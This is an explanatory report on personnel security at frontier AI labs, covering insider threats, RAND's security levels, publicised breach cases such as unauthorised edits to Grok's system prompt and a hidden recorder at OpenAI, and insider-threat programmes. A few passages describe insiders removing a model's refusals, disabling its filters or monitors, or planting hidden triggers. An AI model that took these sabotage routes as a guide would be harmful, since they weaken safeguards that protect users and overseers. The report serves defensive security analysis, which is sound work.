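# Personnel security at frontier AI labs, and whether a breach at one employer follows a worker to the next

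## What personnel security means at a frontier AI lab

Personnel security is the measures an organisation takes, from hiring to departure, to limit the harm its own people can do to it. It has become a concern at frontier AI labs, the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because their staff handle files and methods that criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services would want. They also change employers often, and many move to another lab. If a lab dismisses someone for breaking a security rule, what stops that person from having the same access at a rival a month later?

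There are very few arrangements designed to make a breach at one frontier AI lab follow a worker to a rival. The rival may run its own checks, and the former employer may or may not disclose what happened. A breach is an act that violates the employer's security, safety or confidentiality rules, and it is only alleged until the person admits it or someone establishes it. Cross-employer accountability means any arrangement by which a breach at one employer affects a person's access or hiring at another. People who leave a lab may take its secrets with them. Someone who copied files or switched off a monitor at one lab may also do it again at the next, putting that lab's secrets at risk. Cross-employer accountability is mainly about this risk of repeat breaches.

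### Insiders and vetting

An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or secrets, including contractors. Until May 2023, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the government's technical authority on personnel security, reserved the word for people who exploit their access for unauthorised purposes, or intend to. NPSA broadened the definition partly because people with legitimate access also cause harm by accident, and partly because its customers were using the same word for the whole workforce and for the few dangerous people in it. The current British definition also includes anyone who "previously had" access, so a researcher who moves from one lab to a rival is an insider at both. The US Department of Commerce defines an insider as a person within a group or organisation, which seems to leave out former staff.

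Vetting means checking a person's identity, history and ties before granting access, and sometimes afterwards. In *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, a 2025 commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Paul Martin notes that governments use "vetting" for nearly all of personnel security, while most other people use it only for screening before a job starts. He would drop the word.

### What an insider can reach, and what harm follows

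The most obvious target for theft is the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who copies the file has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study for which the American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts, compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running a stolen copy. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a stolen copy of such a model took only knowledge of its architecture and some computing power, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief could also run it without the lab's monitoring or restrictions. Defenders have an advantage with weights because the files are so large that unauthorised copying is easier to notice, and because most work with a model does not require reading the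 file itself.

Training methods are far less bulky. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published two years later, examined how techniques and design know-how escape from labs. Some of the most valuable techniques are very short. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Yet a good method can be worth more than a model, because it improves every model its holder trains afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods roughly halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. A stolen method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, all of which a rival lab has.

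Insiders can also use models the lab has not released. They can leak what such a model does and when it will be released, or put it to uses the public version would refuse. Some insiders can also change a model, which may be worse than stealing it. Sella Nevo, first author of the 2024 RAND study, lists malicious modification and sabotage alongside theft in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Someone with the right permissions could remove a model's refusal to help with weapons, disable the filters around it, plant a hidden trigger or ruin a training run. Nevo therefore wants labs to harden every interface to the weights so that no one, staff included, can alter them alone. He also doubts that labs will spend enough on this unprompted, because they bear only part of the harm. For example, a backdoor that a foreign state plants for use in wartime does not reduce the company's peacetime profits.

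RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some held that a lab cannot secure its weights unless it cuts the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

Much of this lies outside cybersecurity, because cybersecurity protects systems and data from unauthorized users, and insiders are authorized. Martin calls it a mistake to treat personnel security as a branch of cybersecurity, and the 2026 RAND work supports him. The experts at its workshop ranked human intelligence as the top threat, including bribes, extortion, planted job candidates, and friendly questions at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also report that the experts thought even the weakest class of attacker could exploit former employees. The fields do overlap. Software that flags an unusual download belongs to both, though it can't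 flag a conversation over dinner. Tight limits on what staff can do with the weights also hamper an outsider who has stolen an employee's login.

Whistleblowing, by contrast, means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who might act on it. If the report contains information that the employer's rules keep confidential, the employer can call it a breach. But good personnel security depends on people speaking up. Martin thinks colleagues and managers are often the best or only detectors of insider risk, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a channel for reporting security concerns without fear of reprisal among their fairly basic measures.

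### RAND's five security levels

Much of the discussion of lab security uses terms from RAND's 2024 study, which defined five security levels by the attacker that each should stop. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, which RAND pictures as one person with a few days and up to $1,000. SL2 should stop most opportunistic professionals, pictured as one capable hacker with several weeks and $10,000. SL3 is for criminal syndicates and insiders, meaning either ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million or a single employee with far less money but far better access. SL4 should stop the standard operations of leading state hacking groups (a hundred people, a year and $10 million). At SL5, a lab could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, each backed by a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion. Every level includes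 the measures of the levels below it. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a task force that is now drafting a standard for it.

For personnel security, the important difference is between SL2 and SL3. SL2 does not cover insiders, though RAND says they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. When Nevo reviewed the labs' public commitments, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Actual practice may have fallen short of even SL2. Lisa Thiergart, who helps lead the SL5 task force, said in a talk called *Security* that researchers' own laptops sometimes still held model weights, which RAND's benchmark for SL2 rules out.

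### Four stages, and the one without an owner

Personnel security covers four stages: before hiring, during employment, at departure and at the next employer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer the most detailed public list of measures for AI labs. They sort the measures into five "insight security levels" (ISL1 to ISL5). Each level addresses the same attackers as the corresponding 2024 level but concerns methods instead of weights. Here are their main personnel measures, arranged by stage.

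| Stage | Who acts | Main measures, with the level at which each begins |
|---|---|---|
| Before hiring | The lab that is hiring | Background screening for sensitive roles (ISL3); government clearance or an equivalent for certain methods (ISL5) |
| During employment | The current lab | Security training and a protected reporting channel (ISL2); software that learns each user's habits and flags departures from them, plus random spot checks (ISL3); travel approval, disclosure of relationships that could expose staff to pressure, and compulsory holidays during which a colleague takes over (ISL4) |
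| At departure | The lab that the worker is leaving | Prompt removal of access, recovery of devices, confirmation that personal accounts hold no company data, a reminder of confidentiality duties (ISL2) |
| At the next employer | Nobody | None |

The last row is empty partly because the RAND team considered only what a developer can do within its own organisation and left regulation and industry-wide standards to others. No regulator or industry body has taken on that work in AI. The team treats former employees as a separate threat and notes that many may not realise that what they know is proprietary. It recommends confidentiality agreements, screening at departure and clear warnings about the consequences of disclosure. The former employer applies all of these to protect its own secrets, and they don't protect the lab that hires the person next.

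The next lab has its own hiring stage and might screen carefully, but it lacks information. Checks of official records are only as good as the records, as Martin points out, and a clean result does not prove that someone behaved well in the past. If a lab dismisses a researcher quietly, without going to the police or to court, the next lab's check may find nothing. Accusations occasionally become public, though nobody knows how many never do. Barret Zoph, for example, left the start-up Thinking Machines in January 2026 over what Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* calls "alleged misconduct" and rejoined OpenAI.

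It is less clear how much weight the next lab should give a past breach if it learns of one. Martin says there is too little solid evidence about which behaviours give early warning of insider harm, and thinks some published lists of warning signs are little more than guesswork. An established breach is surely better evidence than an item on such a list. But someone who sent a document to a personal account in a hurry and someone who sold one to a competitor have both broken a confidentiality rule, and it would be odd to expect them to behave the same way in their next job.

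### A small and fast labour market

All this matters more because many AI researchers who leave a lab go to its competitors. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Zeki, which used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the preceding twelve months, 60% went to three competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. People also move in groups. When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed.

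Stays are often short. The venture capital firm SignalFire measured how many of the people the labs hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. The figure was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Those numbers predate the hiring contests of the past two years, so I would not rely on them for the present rate. Growth has since become at least as important as departures. Zeki puts the annual growth of research and engineering staff at roughly 97% for OpenAI and 152% for Anthropic. At those rates, at least three in five of Anthropic's research and engineering staff at the end of a year joined during that year, as did about half of OpenAI's, so their managers have had little time to get to know them.

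Pay explains some of the movement. Google once paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, with part of his start-up's team, but he left for OpenAI in June 2026. Axios attributes such prices to the most coveted researchers' judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and ability to attract other scientists. Much of the knowledge a new employer pays for is the same knowledge that the old employer's security team worries about.

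Luke Metz left OpenAI in 2024 for Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 and joined Meta in August, moving through three frontier labs in eight months. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) confirmed the Meta hire through a source. According to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*, the anonymous account that broke the news said he left OpenAI on a Friday and joined Meta the next day, though neither company has confirmed the dates. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Metz broke any rule. But a timetable like that leaves a new employer no time between jobs to make enquiries, so it has to do any checks while the candidate still works for a competitor.

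Other departures are slow, so a researcher can decide to leave long before the departure stage begins and keep full access in the meantime. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch put off leaving until Meta had launched its Muse models and assistant. Again there is no hint of wrongdoing, and an employer might well welcome the delay.

With so few employers, cross-employer accountability would be fairly easy to organise, but mistakes would do serious harm. A record of breaches shared by just Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI would have reached the next employer of most people who left DeepMind in the year that Zeki studied. A false entry could have stopped someone who had done nothing wrong from being hired by any of the three.

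## Which acts count as a breach, and what happened to the people accused

A lab considering a hire from a rival may hear only that the rival dismissed the person for misconduct. The person might have sold a training method to a competitor or inflated an expense claim. To tell these apart, the new employer needs to know which rule the person broke, whether they meant to, how strong the evidence is and how much harm the breach did. Even in the best-known public cases, outsiders can seldom answer all four questions.

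### Four dimensions of a breach

Security rules govern who may enter a room, open a file or change a system. Confidentiality rules govern what staff may tell or send to other people. Safety rules concern how the models behave. They might require certain tests before a release, or forbid anyone to switch off the software that monitors a model while it runs. General misconduct covers what almost any employer forbids, such as harassment or fraud. A single act can break more than one kind of rule. For example, an engineer who opens a restricted file without permission and sends it to a friend at another lab breaks both a security rule and a confidentiality rule.

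The kind of rule someone broke matters because the next lab has to decide what to give them access to. If they deliberately bypassed the controls on one lab's model weights, that bears directly on whether another lab should give them access to its own. Harassment is weak evidence that someone would copy files, though it may be an excellent reason not to hire them. Fraud falls in between, since it involves deceiving an employer for gain.

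Labs also have different rules. Keeping model weights on a laptop would be a breach at a strict lab but might be routine at a lax one. A new employer therefore learns more from a description of what someone did than from the word "breach".

Breaches range in intent from mistakes, through negligence, to knowing acts. A mistake is an act that the person did not intend, or did not realise was against the rules. Fortune reported in March 2026, for example, that Anthropic had mistakenly leaked the source code of its AI coding tool. An accident like that is poor evidence that the person responsible would leak something on purpose. Negligence is a failure to take the care that the job requires, such as leaving an unlocked laptop on a train after training that warned against it. In a knowing breach, the person understands the rule and breaks it anyway. In a March 2024 indictment, for example, the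 US Justice Department accused a Google engineer of copying AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly affiliated with AI companies in China.

Employers can usually see what someone did, for example from a log of files leaving the company, more easily than why they did it. Even among people who knowingly break a confidentiality rule, some do so to warn the public.

A breach can be admitted, found by a court, found by the employer or only alleged. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while American civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. An employer can set whatever standard it likes, and outsiders rarely learn what it is. One lab might spend a month examining logs and interviewing witnesses before deciding that an employee broke a rule, while a manager at another might decide in an afternoon. Both labs could call the result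 a finding of misconduct. An arrest or a criminal charge is only an allegation, though a prosecutor has had to put some evidence before a judge or a grand jury.

The harm a breach causes is easy to overrate because much of it depends on luck. If someone emails a training method to the wrong address, the result depends on who opens it. The next employer should therefore consider the harm the act could have caused as well as the harm it did cause. Harm is also hard to measure when a breach exposes an idea, because the lab still has the idea and may never find out who else has it.

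Intent and proof probably deserve the most weight in a hiring decision. If a court has found that someone knowingly copied restricted files, another lab has good reason to keep them away from sensitive work, even if the files never reached anyone else. A damaging mistake that someone reported at once might give the lab no such reason. Holding it against them at their next job would also discourage their colleagues from reporting their own mistakes.

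### Barret Zoph and Thinking Machines

Zoph was a co-founder and the chief technology officer of Thinking Machines, the start-up led by Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI. On Wednesday 14 January 2026, Murati announced that the company had "parted ways" with him. An hour later, according to The Information, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, announced that OpenAI had hired Zoph and two of his colleagues, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. All three had worked at OpenAI before.

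The companies gave their staff different accounts of Zoph's firing. Murati told her staff that Thinking Machines had fired him for "unethical conduct". Simo told her staff that Zoph had informed Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on the Wednesday. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes Simo's memo as saying of the supposed ethical reasons, "We do not share these concerns." According to The Independent, Zoph said the company fired him only after it learned he would be leaving, and never cited unethical conduct to him. He called any suggestion otherwise "false and defamatory".

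So everyone agrees that Thinking Machines fired him, but the reason is disputed. "Unethical conduct" does not identify a rule, and the company gave Fortune no explanation on the record. An unverified claim that he had passed on confidential information also circulated. Proof of it would have established a confidentiality breach, which is what another lab would most want to know about. Without that proof, outsiders can't tell what he is supposed to have done or whether he did it.

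Each company stood to gain from its own account. Thinking Machines had reportedly been discussing a fundraising round at a valuation of $50 billion, and investors might worry less about a co-founder the company had dismissed than about one a rival had lured away. OpenAI had been recruiting Zoph for several weeks and had little reason to look for grounds to stop. Either account could still be true, but a third employer would be wise to discount both until it saw evidence.

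OpenAI knew of the accusation, since Simo's memo answered it, but how much it knew about the conduct is less clear. It may have investigated and found nothing, thought the conduct unimportant, or taken Zoph's word. It went ahead with the hiring, and Simo said that Zoph would report to her and that Metz and Schoenholz would report to him. OpenAI had been negotiating for weeks, so it had presumably made most of the decision before it heard the accusation.

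By June, Zoph was leaving OpenAI for the second time, Axios reported. In August he announced that he would join Google DeepMind as vice president of research (Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, 2026, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*). Google could have read about the January dispute in the press. It also had better evidence about him than most employers would, because he had spent six years as a research scientist at Google Brain, which later became part of DeepMind. It is not public whether Google asked Thinking Machines about him. The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* treated the move as neither scandalous nor unusual for the field.

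The public evidence doesn't show whether the accusation against Zoph was true. If it was false, both labs were right to hire him, and a system that blocked either hire would have done him a serious injustice. If it was true and concerned something grave, both labs gave a senior post to someone they should have examined more closely.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed employees for two changes to its chatbot Grok in 2025. Both were changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before it reads a user's message. Editing a system prompt requires no access to the weights and no retraining, and it can alter the answers that every user gets.

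In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore all sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said on X that an employee had made the change because they thought it would help, and had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). In a separate post, he said the employee was formerly at OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said Musk was not involved.

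Babuschkin's remark about OpenAI is weak evidence about the employee. He offered their former employer as an explanation without saying why, and he did not suggest that the person had broken any rule at OpenAI or that xAI had missed a warning when it hired them. The remark also cast suspicion on everyone who had moved from OpenAI to xAI by that date, since a recruiter elsewhere could not have known which of them was responsible.

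It isn't clear that the employee broke a rule. Babuschkin said that code reviewers had missed the change, according to eWeek, which suggests that it went through some kind of review. If so, the reviewers share the blame. He seems to have seen the change as an error of judgement: "We love everyone on the team, and people make mistakes." The employee changed the prompt deliberately, but was mistaken in assuming that the company would want it changed.

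The second incident is easier to classify. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to X users who had asked about something else. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI blamed a prompt change that violated its internal policies. Newsday (2025) reported that an xAI employee had made the change. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that it had investigated and that the change had circumvented its review process for prompts. It promised to start publishing Grok's prompts and to add further checks on employees' changes.

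The employee seems to have bypassed the review knowingly, though xAI did not say what the employee understood or wanted. In both cases, the evidence is the employer's own account. Users could see the February instruction themselves, but only xAI has said who added it and on whose authority. A company in that position has an obvious interest in blaming one employee for an embarrassing answer rather than its management. xAI's account may still be true, and it included the unflattering admission that the company's own review had failed.

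xAI named nobody in either case, and Engadget noted that it did not disclose what had happened to the staff involved in May. Another lab could not learn from the public reports that an applicant had made one of these changes. It could not learn whether the same person had made both, either. Anyone worried about repeat breaches would want to know that first, and for two incidents three months apart at a single company there is no public answer.

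The direct harm was modest, consisting of some slanted or irrelevant political answers that xAI stopped fairly quickly. Someone with the same access could have done more harm. Sella Nevo's concern about staff who can alter a model's weights on their own also applies to its instructions. Instructions are easier to inspect and restore than weights, but also much easier to change.

### The recording device at OpenAI

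On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the criminal complaint that followed. Someone had hidden the device in toilet paper, apparently about two days earlier. Its contents were encrypted. The room regularly hosts discussions of proprietary research, product plans and dealings with governments.

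The complaint accuses an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025 and had no authority to enter the room. It alleges that cameras recorded him near the room on several dates, and that he used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and executives' locations. Someone allegedly used a chatbot account linked to a family member to ask about building a "continuous audio recorder". Investigators say he entered the room on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, OpenAI's security staff reportedly found a second, similar recorder in an unattended bag that also held his wallet and identity card. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

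Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that the engineer is charged with using "or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept oral communications, so an attempt would be enough. The charge carries up to five years in prison. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news outlet Ifeng reported in November.

Hiding a recorder in toilet paper is a deliberate act, so whoever did it knowingly breached security and almost certainly confidentiality too. The open question is whether this engineer did it. The allegations against him are far more specific than anything public about Zoph, and include dates, footage and physical objects that a court can examine. But they are one side's account, and some rely on inference, such as the link between him and a relative's chatbot account.

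TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. That is only partly reassuring, because valuable training methods can be short enough to explain aloud, and officials described an effort to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Public accounts don't establish whether anyone outside OpenAI heard a recording. Reuters has also reported that staff had earlier warned about lax security at the company. If they were right, OpenAI bears some responsibility for how easy it was to plant the recording device, regardless of who did it.

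Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* already described the accused as a former employee. No other lab is known to have considered hiring him. Any that did would now find the case in federal court records or through a web search, but would not have found it before the arrest. The arrest came nine days after the recorder was discovered, and an employer helping the FBI gather evidence can hardly warn a competitor without risking that the suspect hears of it. Researchers can change labs in less than nine days, so a person under secret investigation could start work at a rival that knew nothing about it.

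A public charge creates the opposite danger, that the accusation will follow the engineer even after an acquittal. The headlines will still be there, and a cautious recruiter may read no further. A shared record limited to convictions would be fairer than one that included arrests, but it might contain nothing about a case for months or years.

### Breaches of safety rules

None of these cases clearly shows a lab disciplining someone for breaking a safety rule, rather than for a leak, theft or eavesdropping. The May change to Grok comes closest, because a review of prompt changes is partly a check on what the chatbot will tell people, but xAI announced no discipline.

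Labs have more reason to publicise thefts than safety breaches. A lab that suspects a former employee of taking its secrets can ask a court to stop their use, but it normally has to make the accusation publicly, as xAI did in its suits over its former engineer Xuechen Li. A lab that catches someone skipping a required safety test gains little by announcing it, because customers and regulators would learn that one of its safeguards had failed. Labs probably handle such cases quietly, so a lack of publicity is poor evidence that these breaches are rare. It also means that the next employer is least likely to hear about the kind of breach that could do the most harm to people outside the company.

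Sometimes the employee accuses the lab of neglecting safety. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports on a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who says he repeatedly complained to supervisors that xAI was failing to prioritise safety while developing Grok. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a planned presentation to its leadership about safety issues. If Kim is right, his dismissal is not evidence that he committed a breach, but a record showing only the dismissal would not distinguish him from someone fired for disabling a monitor. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may likewise not be evidence of a breach.

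The table below classifies the four alleged breaches by what is public about them.

| Case | Rule | Intent | Proof | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph, January 2026 | Unspecified; Thinking Machines alleged "unethical conduct" | Unknown | Alleged by the employer; Zoph denies it | None shown |
| Grok, February 2025 | Control over changes to the system prompt, if the change needed approval | Deliberate change; xAI called it a mistake | Employer's account; employee unnamed | Grok briefly ignored sources critical of Musk and Trump |
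| Grok, May 2025 | Security, and arguably safety: review of prompt changes | Probably knowing | Employer's finding; employee unnamed | Irrelevant political claims in replies to X users |
| OpenAI recorder, September 2026 | Security and confidentiality | Knowing, whoever did it | Criminal charge; not-guilty plea | No sign of access to weights; any loss of conversations unknown |

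## Insider threat programmes: how breaches are noticed and recorded

A breach can follow a worker to another lab only if someone at the first lab noticed it and wrote it down. xAI reversed the February change to Grok after users pointed it out, and the recording device case at OpenAI began when staff found the recorder. Organisations use insider threat programmes to notice such acts sooner, by pooling what their departments know about the people who have access. The US government has required its own agencies to have these programmes since 2011, and its defence contractors since 2016. Frontier labs now have insider-risk teams too, but no outside body tells them what to record about a person.

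### How a US defence programme works

*Executive Order 13587*, which Barack Obama signed in October 2011, required every agency that uses classified networks to name a senior official, set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance. It also gave a task force drawn from several departments a year to write minimum standards. The White House traced the order to a review that followed WikiLeaks' publication of classified US documents.

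Companies that hold classified information have a parallel duty under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.7 Procedures* to "gather, integrate, and report" information that may indicate an insider threat. Each company puts a senior official in charge. The Defense Security Service's *Industrial Security Letter* (2016), guidance on an earlier version of the rule, required a written plan and an official who was a US citizen with a clearance and enough authority to run the programme effectively.

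The official's first job is to bring together information from human resources, security, IT and the legal department. Suppose an engineer has just resigned, has visited the office on three Sundays, has downloaded far more than usual and is in a dispute over unpaid stock. Each fact has an innocent explanation and is known to a different department, but someone who sees all four has a reason to ask questions.

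The programme looks for information that falls under the 13 guidelines the government uses to decide who may hold a security clearance. They cover matters such as debts, foreign contacts, drug use and the mishandling of protected information. Some of this information comes from software that monitors classified systems, and some from colleagues, who take insider-threat training before they get access and every year afterwards. Contractors were also told in the 2016 letter to look for patterns of carelessness, even where no single lapse was serious enough to report.

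Staff investigate an alert by checking whether ordinary work explains it, and they may speak to a manager or interview the employee. If classified information may have been lost or compromised, the contractor has to open a preliminary inquiry at once and send the government its findings. It must also report on the individual responsible if the violation involved deliberate disregard of the rules, gross negligence or repeated carelessness. A single honest mistake does not normally require one.

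Contractors must also report "adverse information" about employees who hold clearances. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020), the full contractor rule, defines this as any information, other than rumour, that reflects badly on an employee's integrity or character, or suggests that the person may be less able to protect classified information. The duty continues after the employee leaves, so a company can't avoid reporting by accepting a resignation. If federal investigators later examine a present or former employee, the company must give them the personnel file, the supervisor's file and any relevant security and IT records they request.

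Frontier labs differ from contractors mainly in where the record of a breach goes. A contractor's report goes to a government office, which still has it when the person applies for cleared work elsewhere. A lab may keep an equally careful record, but it normally stays in the lab's own files. A lab that takes on classified work has to follow the contractor rule for its cleared employees, but the rule doesn't cover researchers without clearances, however valuable the files they can open.

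The defence system also gives some protection to people who report wrongdoing. The executive order forbids the bodies it created from trying to detect or deter disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. Contractors must tell their staff about government hotlines where they can report security problems without going through their employer.

### Warning signs that colleagues keep to themselves

Insider threat programmes depend heavily on what colleagues report. The *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney et al., 2005), by the US Secret Service and CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 cases in which insiders had sabotaged computer systems. About 80% of the saboteurs had worried people at work with their behaviour before they attacked, for example by arguing with co-workers or missing shifts. More than half of the saboteurs had already left the organisation when they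 attacked. A manager who puts up with an administrator's outbursts may not think to tell the people who control the administrator's passwords.

CERT's later work found that many scientists and engineers who stole intellectual property from their employers took material they had worked on themselves, often within about a month of resigning. CERT therefore advises employers to review a departing employee's recent activity. That would suit AI labs, where people resign often, but it would miss anyone who memorised a method or copied it a year earlier.

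*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, collects cases from nuclear sites, armies and intelligence services. One of its lessons is that organisations shouldn't assume that anyone will read the warning signs correctly. One example is Nidal Hasan, the US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. The way he spoke about violent extremism had alarmed colleagues and instructors during his training in Washington, but his official evaluations praised him. The Army promoted him and posted him to Fort Hood, where his new commanders had a file that left out most of what his previous commanders knew.

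The Army is one employer with one personnel system, and the information was still lost in a transfer. Colleagues may be unsure of what they saw, or unwilling to damage someone's career over it. A supervisor who expects a difficult subordinate to leave soon has even less reason to start a formal process. The same problems apply to a lab whose researchers stay for a year or two.

These studies, however, start from people who did serious harm and look back for signs, without counting the people who showed the same signs and did nothing. Many harmless employees argue with their co-workers, for example. Measuring how well a warning sign predicts harm would require comparing such employees with known insiders, of whom there are few. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025), which reviews software for detecting insiders at nuclear sites, found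 so few known incidents that developers have to test their systems on substitute measures, which may not predict how well the software works in practice.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Imagine a lab with 3,000 staff, 3 of whom are malicious, and a test that catches 80% of malicious people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. On average, the test will catch 2.4 of the 3 malicious people and flag about 150 of the 2,997 innocent ones, for a total of about 152 people flagged. A flagged person is about 16 times as likely to be malicious as a random employee, but the chance is still only about 1.6%.

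The US National Research Council published a well-known calculation of this kind in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review that the Department of Energy commissioned when it was using polygraphs to screen staff at its nuclear laboratories. The Council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and gave the polygraph an accuracy index of 0.90, which it thought generous. At that accuracy, a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen innocent person 90% of the time. The Council then calculated the results for two failure thresholds, one low enough to catch most spies and the other high enough to spare most innocent people.

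| Test | People tested | Malicious | Flagged | Malicious among the flagged | Malicious people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical AI lab | 3,000 | 3 | about 152 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 |
| Polygraph, set to catch most spies | 10,000 | 10 | 1,606 | 8 | 2 |
| Polygraph, set to spare the innocent | 10,000 | 10 | 41 | 2 | 8 |

At the low threshold, about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. The high threshold fails far fewer innocent staff, but 8 of the 10 spies pass and may look more trustworthy as a result. The Council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees, although it accepted that the prospect of a test might deter some people or prompt confessions. Federal law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants or staff, so American labs could not simply copy the practice.

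Combining evidence helps reduce false alarms. If the hypothetical lab gave its 152 flagged people a second test with the same accuracy, about 9 would fail again, and roughly 2 of them would be guilty. An investigator could look at 9 people properly. But this assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is often untrue. A researcher who runs experiments at night may trigger alarms for both unusual logins and unusual visits to the building.

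Continuous monitoring produces more false alarms because it tests everyone repeatedly. If software wrongly flagged each employee on one working day in a thousand, a lab of 3,000 people would get about three false alarms per working day, or about 750 a year.

A lab can tolerate false alarms if it treats each alarm as a reason for a quiet check, but it should not tell other employers about an alarm. If the hypothetical lab passed on the names of everyone its test flagged, about 150 innocent people would be under suspicion when they next applied for a job, and the recruiter could not tell them from the guilty. Any information passed to a worker's next employer should come from the inquiry.

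### What the AI labs do now

Labs have put much of their effort into limiting what any one person can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on security, which draws on what its member companies publish and on talks with their security experts, recommends that staff get only the access their work requires and that at least two administrators act together on critical tasks. It also recommends that labs log what users do, run tools that spot unusual behaviour, keep accurate records of who has which permissions, and train staff to recognise insider threats.

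Two-person approval doesn't require judging anyone's character, so its effectiveness doesn't depend on the base rate, but it does need proper enforcement. xAI already had a review process for Grok's instructions in May 2025, and one employee got round it. The Forum's brief doesn't advise labs on what to record about a person who breaks these rules, or whom to tell.

Some controls are physical. OpenAI uses turnstiles and closed-off "tented spaces" in its offices, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The arrest of the OpenAI engineer added to the pressure for such measures. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton,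 2026), researchers said that AI companies needed tighter controls on what employees can access.

The labs have also recruited people who used to do this work for governments. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000.

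This growth is less dramatic when compared with the growth of the companies. If nobody left, and ignoring anyone hired before 2024, Anthropic's counterintelligence staff would have grown from 23 at the end of 2025 to 56 in November 2026, an increase of about 140%. That is slightly below Zeki's growth figure for Anthropic's research and engineering staff, so the company may have only about as many counterintelligence staff per researcher as it had a year earlier. The Information's *AI Startups Continue to Masquerade as SaaS Businesses* also reported that OpenAI had laid off some of its "insider risk" employees.

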